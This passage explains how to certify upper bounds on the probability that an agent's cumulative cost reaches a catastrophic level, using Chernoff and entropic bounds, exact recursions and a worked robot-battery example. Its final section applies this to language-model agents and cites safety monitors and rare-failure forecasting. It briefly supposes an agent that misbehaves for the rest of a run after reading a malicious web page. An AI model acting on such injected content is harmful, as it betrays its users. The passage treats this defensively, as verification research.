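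However, the result assumes that a new model is drawn independently at every step. Usually the model is unknown but fixed, so any error persists through the whole run. Suppose nine agents in ten have a sound sensor and never cause an incident, while one in ten has a faulty sensor and causes one with probability 0.01 per step. The average incident probability is 0.001 per step, so the recursion gives the careful agent's bound of 7.8 × 10⁻⁷. But an agent with a faulty sensor has 10 or more incidents in 54% of runs, so the true exceedance probability across all agents is 5.4%.

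For a fixed policy, the correct calculation is to compute M(λ) separately for each model and average the results. In the sensor example, the best Chernoff bound from this average is about 21%. This bound is valid, but it depends on the prior. If a verifier starts with a uniform prior on the failure probability and sees n clean runs, the average failure probability is 1/(n + 2), which is of the same order as the limit from counting. A more optimistic prior gives a lower figure from the same data.

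Optimising the policy is much harder when the unknown model is fixed. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) note in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* that even maximising the average expected return over several fixed models is NP-hard, although an ordinary recursion solves the problem if the model is redrawn. They also study planners that compute the expected return in each model and then apply a risk measure across the models. Under mild conditions, the recursion works only if that measure is the worst case, the best case or the average.

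The agent learns about the model as it acts, which makes the problem harder. *Risk Filtering and Risk-Averse Control of Markovian Systems Subject to Model Uncertainty* (Bielecki, Cialenco and Ruszczyński, 2022) derives a recursion for this case that tracks the current probabilities of the models along with the state. In the sensor example, a single incident proves that the sensor is faulty. If the agent can stop the run at that point, its total never exceeds 1. A planner using the average model would have no reason to treat the first incident as a warning, because in that model past incidents carry no information about future ones.

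## Deciding whether the bound suits the certificate you need

A verifier with a trusted model can often do better than the Chernoff bound. If the costs are small whole numbers, the verifier can compute the exceedance probability exactly. If the catastrophe is a single event, the verifier doesn't need to add up costs. The Chernoff bound is most useful when the exact computation is too large, or when separate teams each model part of a system.

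### Computing the probability exactly

Let F_k(s, b) be the probability that an agent in state s with k steps left will still incur a cost of b or more. With nonnegative costs, F_k(s, b) is 1 whenever b is zero or less, and F_0(s, b) is 0 for any positive b. Otherwise

F_k(s, b) = Σ P(s′|s, a) F_{k−1}(s′, b − g(s, a, s′)).

If costs are whole numbers, b takes c different positive values, so this recursion needs about c times as much work as solving the exponential Bellman equation. For the model with 100,000 states and 1,000 steps, solving that equation took five billion multiplications. At a billion multiplications per second, the exact recursion takes 50 seconds for c = 10. For c = 10,000, it takes 14 hours and must store a billion numbers at each step.

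In one pass, the TVI-DP algorithm by Hou and colleagues finds the best policy for every catastrophic-cost threshold up to a chosen maximum.

This method can also handle real-valued costs if the verifier rounds each step cost up to a multiple of some unit u. Any run that reached c before rounding still does, so the computed probability is an upper bound. Over T steps, rounding adds less than Tu to the total. With 1,000 steps and u = c/100,000, it adds less than 1% of c, but the counter needs 100,000 levels.

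### Why exact answers can be expensive

A catastrophic level of one million has seven digits, but the counter needs a million levels, and each extra digit multiplies the work by ten. Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, so the counter takes exponential time when costs are written in binary. Haase and Kiefer studied whether any method can avoid exponential time. Their problem is to decide whether the total cost stays within a budget with at least a given probability.

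| Model | Complexity of the exact decision |
|---|---|
| Markov chain (fixed policy), acyclic | PP-complete |
| Markov chain, general | in PSPACE |
| MDP, acyclic | PSPACE-complete |
| MDP, general | EXP-complete |

In an acyclic model, no run visits the same state twice before it ends. A model is acyclic if its state includes the number of steps left.

PP is the class of problems that ask whether a fast randomised program outputs "yes" at least half the time. To see why the fixed-policy problem is hard, suppose that each of 100 components fails independently with probability 1/2, and that each failure has its own cost. The exceedance probability is the share of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of failures whose total cost is at least c. Haase and Kiefer's hardness proof uses a counting problem of this kind. A fast method for every such problem would solve all NP-complete problems quickly, so a verifier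 shouldn't expect one. M(λ) is easy to compute in this example because it is a product of 100 simple factors.

*Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* (Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey, 2016) later lowered the upper limit for Markov chains with cycles from PSPACE to the counting hierarchy, which theorists believe is smaller.

PSPACE-complete problems need only moderate memory, but all known methods for solving them can take exponential time. A verifier faces this difficulty when looking for the policy with the lowest exceedance probability, or when the certificate must cover every policy. The best action can depend on the exact cost so far, so writing down the best policy may take a huge table.

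EXP-completeness is stronger because it rules out a polynomial-time method without assuming an unproved conjecture. However, Haase and Kiefer's proof needs budgets that combine several inequalities, such as requiring a total of exactly T. They leave open whether the problem is as hard for general MDPs when the budget is a single catastrophic level.

Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) proved a related result for a single limit in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*. Deciding whether a given first action is best for reaching a target within H steps is EXP-complete when H is written in binary. The same holds for maximising expected reward over H steps, so even risk-neutral planning can be hard when the horizon is very long.

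These results all concern exact decisions in the worst case. To show that a probability is below 10⁻⁵, a verifier only needs a low enough upper bound, and the size of the cost numbers hardly affects the Chernoff bound. Switching from kilowatt-hours to watt-hours makes the cost counter 1,000 times longer but leaves the exponential recursion unchanged, because λ shrinks by the same factor. Baier and colleagues point out that a policy based on the state alone can optimise the entropic value, whereas optimising quantiles of the total cost can require exponential memory.

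A bound that is easy to compute can also be useless. Haase and Kiefer give a formula for a budget that every policy meets with a chosen probability, using only the number of states, the smallest transition probability and the largest step cost. With ten states, a smallest probability of 0.01 and a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁵, this budget is about 10²² times the largest step cost.

### Choosing a certificate

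A verifier can go down this table and stop at the first row that fits.

| Situation | Certificate |
|---|---|
| No trusted model | Limit from counting failures in test runs |
| The catastrophe is one event, such as a collision | Reachability analysis |
| Known model, and the cost counter is affordable, with rounding if necessary | Exact recursion on the augmented state |
| Known model, with rare disasters on top of routine costs | Probability of a disaster plus a Chernoff bound for the rest |
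| Known model, with many small or real-valued costs | Chernoff bound |
| Independent subsystems with separate models | Chernoff bound from the product of their moments |

Reachability analysis computes the probability that a run ever enters a set of bad states. For a finite model this is a standard calculation on the ordinary states, with no λ to choose. Infinite models need a certificate function. Abate and colleagues use the example of a random walk that moves up with probability 0.51, moves down with probability 0.49 and stops if it hits 0. Starting from 10, it reaches 50 with probability 38%, and the function

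(1 − (49/51)^x) / (1 − (49/51)^50)

proves this exactly. The exponential function exp(λ(x − 50)) can't prove any bound here. The walk drifts upwards, so this function rises in expectation for every positive λ.

The exact table covers every catastrophic level up to its maximum, so needing many levels favours the Chernoff bound only in some cases. Stored values of M(λ) also cover higher levels and levels that nobody had chosen when the computation ran. They need very little space, so a supplier can publish them without publishing the model.

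*Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) offers two further methods for programs with loops. The simpler one runs each loop a fixed number of times and treats the remaining probability as if it could fall on any outcome. The other searches for a geometrically shrinking bound on the whole distribution, which covers every catastrophic level at once. Such a bound doesn't exist for every program, and the search doesn't scale to very large programs. Both methods require variables to be nonnegative whole numbers.

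### Combining independent subsystems

If J = J₁ + J₂ and the two parts are independent, then

E[exp(λJ)] = E[exp(λJ₁)] × E[exp(λJ₂)].

The exponential moments multiply, so the entropic values add up, provided that both use the same λ.

Suppose that a vehicle's drive and its heater share a 10 kWh battery, and that each supplier has a model only of its own part. The drive's energy use is Gaussian with a mean of 5 kWh and a standard deviation of 0.6. The heater comes on during each of 20 legs with probability 0.1, independently, and uses 0.5 kWh when it does. Each supplier reports its entropic value at an agreed list of λ values:

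| λ (per kWh) | Drive | Heater | Sum | Bound on P(J ≥ 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.36 | 1.59 | 6.95 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 5.54 | 1.99 | 7.53 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3.5 | 5.63 | 2.22 | 7.85 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 5.72 | 2.47 | 8.19 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The best bound is about 11 times the true probability, 4.8 × 10⁻⁵.

The suppliers could instead divide the battery between them, with 7 kWh for the drive and 3 kWh for the heater. The best Chernoff bounds are 0.39% for the drive reaching 7 kWh and 1.07% for the heater exceeding 3 kWh. Their sum is 1.5%, 27 times the combined bound. It is larger because, under a fixed division, a run counts as a failure whenever one part exceeds its share, even if the other has energy to spare.

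The fixed division's one advantage is that it doesn't require independence. If cold water makes both the drive and the heater use more energy, the product of the moments can be too low, but the 1.5% still holds as long as each supplier's model is right.

### A certification from requirement to verdict

A robot inspects a pipe in missions of 100 moves, starting in a clear stretch. A move through a clear stretch uses 1 Wh, and a move through silt uses an amount uniformly distributed between 2 and 4 Wh. The next stretch is silted with probability 0.05 if the current one is clear and 0.5 if it is silted. The battery holds 190 Wh, and the owner requires a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁵ per mission.

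**The claim.** On a mission of 100 moves along the fixed route, P(J ≥ 190) ≤ 10⁻⁵.

**The choice of λ.** The expected cost is 118 Wh, so λ has to be at least ln(10⁵)/(190 − 118) = 0.16. A sweep in ordinary arithmetic gives:

| λ (per Wh) | ρ(λ) | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 123.4 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.2 | 132.2 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.3 | 145.9 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.4 | 164.1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The verifier picks λ = 0.3.

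**The upper bound on M(λ).** At this λ, a move multiplies the exponential by e^0.3 = 1.34986 in a clear stretch and by an average of (e^1.2 − e^0.6)/0.6 = 2.49667 in silt. The verifier assigns the weight 1 to clear stretches and 4.06 to silted ones, and checks that no move raises the expected weighted value by a factor of more than 1.5564:

- Clear: 1.34986 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4.06) = 1.55639, which is below 1.5564 × 1.
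- Silted: 2.49667 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4.06) = 6.3166, which is below 1.5564 × 4.06 = 6.3189.

Both weights are at least 1 and the robot starts in a clear stretch, so M(0.3) ≤ 1.5564¹⁰⁰. Anyone can repeat this check with a pocket calculator.

The bound is e^−57 × 1.5564¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. This is higher than the 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ in the sweep because the weights are a simpler certificate than the full recursion.

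The robot passes. The approximation for long runs suggests a true probability of about 10⁻⁷, but the report should certify only the bound of 2.9 × 10⁻⁶.

For a model this small, an exact recursion with rounded costs would take little compute and give a tighter result. The Chernoff calculation becomes worthwhile when there are thousands of states and the cost counter no longer fits in memory.

### What a reviewer should ask for

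| Item | The robot's report | If the report omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | fixed route | Void: another policy can have a larger M(λ) |
| Horizon | 100 moves | Void: M(λ) grows with every move |
| Discounting | none | Void: a discounted value can be far too low |
| Direction of numerical error | rounded up, inequalities checked | Void as a proof: the value may be too low |
| Risk parameter | 0.3 per Wh | The reviewer can't convert the entropic value |
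| Model assumptions | silt probabilities and energy ranges | Nobody can tell when the bound applies |

The bound is sensitive to the horizon. With 120 moves instead of 100, the same calculation at λ = 0.3 gives a bound of 2%. The reviewer should also check that the requirement and the bound cover the same period. Over 10,000 missions, a bound of 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per mission allows up to a 2.9% chance of at least one failure.

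A missing λ is easy to fix, but the reviewer shouldn't guess it. The certified entropic value is 147.5 Wh, which would support a bound of only 1.4% if λ were 0.1.

The claim depends on the model's assumptions. If silt follows a clear stretch with probability 0.07 instead of 0.05, the best bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the robot fails the requirement.

### Agents built on language models

For an agent that runs on a language model, the main obstacle is the assumptions about the formal model. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes formal models of such agents whose states record the task, the memory, the history of tool calls, and facts such as whether the agent has exceeded its budget. But nobody has proven limits on the probabilities of moving between these states, so verifiers have to estimate those probabilities from recorded runs.

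*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this for simulated household robots controlled by GPT-4o mini. It sorts situations into a few abstract states, such as "stove on, agent out of the kitchen", and learns a Markov chain from 30 runs per task. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the learned probabilities are within 0.1 of the true ones would take between 530 and 100,000 runs. An error of 0.1 is still 10,000 times as large as a target of 10⁻⁵, and the guarantee doesn't cover abstract states that leave out something important.

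The chain is still useful for monitoring. At its strictest setting, the monitor cut unsafe outcomes from 40.6% to 2.6%, although task completion fell from 59.4% to 10.4%.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds tests that a reviewer could ask for. They check whether the next state depends on earlier states as well as the present one, and whether the fitted chain predicts how long new runs take to succeed. On seven sets of simulated runs, the predicted success curves were within 0.053 of the observed ones. Agreement within 0.053 can't show whether the chain accurately estimates the probability of events that happen once in 100,000 runs.

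For such rare events, the learned chain mostly reflects how its designers handle missing data. Both methods add 1 to the count of each transition they allow. If a state came up 1,000 times without leading directly to failure, this rule gives failure a probability of about 1 in 1,000 instead of zero. The verifier would learn very little about the agent from an exponential moment computed with either number.

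The conversion can still support a conditional claim. If each of an agent's 1,000 tool calls causes an incident with probability at most 0.001, whatever has happened earlier in the run, then the probability of 10 or more incidents is at most 7.8 × 10⁻⁷. But tests can't establish that this condition holds for every possible history. If the agent encounters a malicious web page in one run in 10,000 and misbehaves for the rest of that run as a result, the true probability of 10 or more incidents is around 10⁻⁴.

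In some settings the verifier can avoid this problem. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) assumes a known MDP for the environment and a language model that picks its action from the present state alone. The language model is then a policy, so a standard model checker can compute, for example, the probability of running out of fuel. Software outside the agent can also enforce a limit. If a payment system refuses any purchase that would bring the total to c or more, the agent can't spend c through that system.

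Developers who want to estimate rare failures without a transition model can extrapolate from tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability p that each test prompt produces a harmful response, and convert it to the score −ln(−ln p). They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher, and extend it to predict how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger deployment. In their misuse tests, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A Chernoff bound from a correct model is never too low, so these forecasts can't replace it in a certificate. They also estimate the risk from the single worst prompt, not from a cost that builds up over a run.

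The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Even then, a test set can easily miss a rare kind of dangerous prompt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested on toxic prompts from real users. They propose training the model itself so that its highest risk scores follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments.

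Other recent work estimates the tail more directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each prompt's risk more efficiently, then extrapolates to unseen prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts from an explicitly defined distribution lead to severe behaviour. Its result is a probability rather than just a list of failures, but it applies to actual use only if users' prompts follow a similar distribution.
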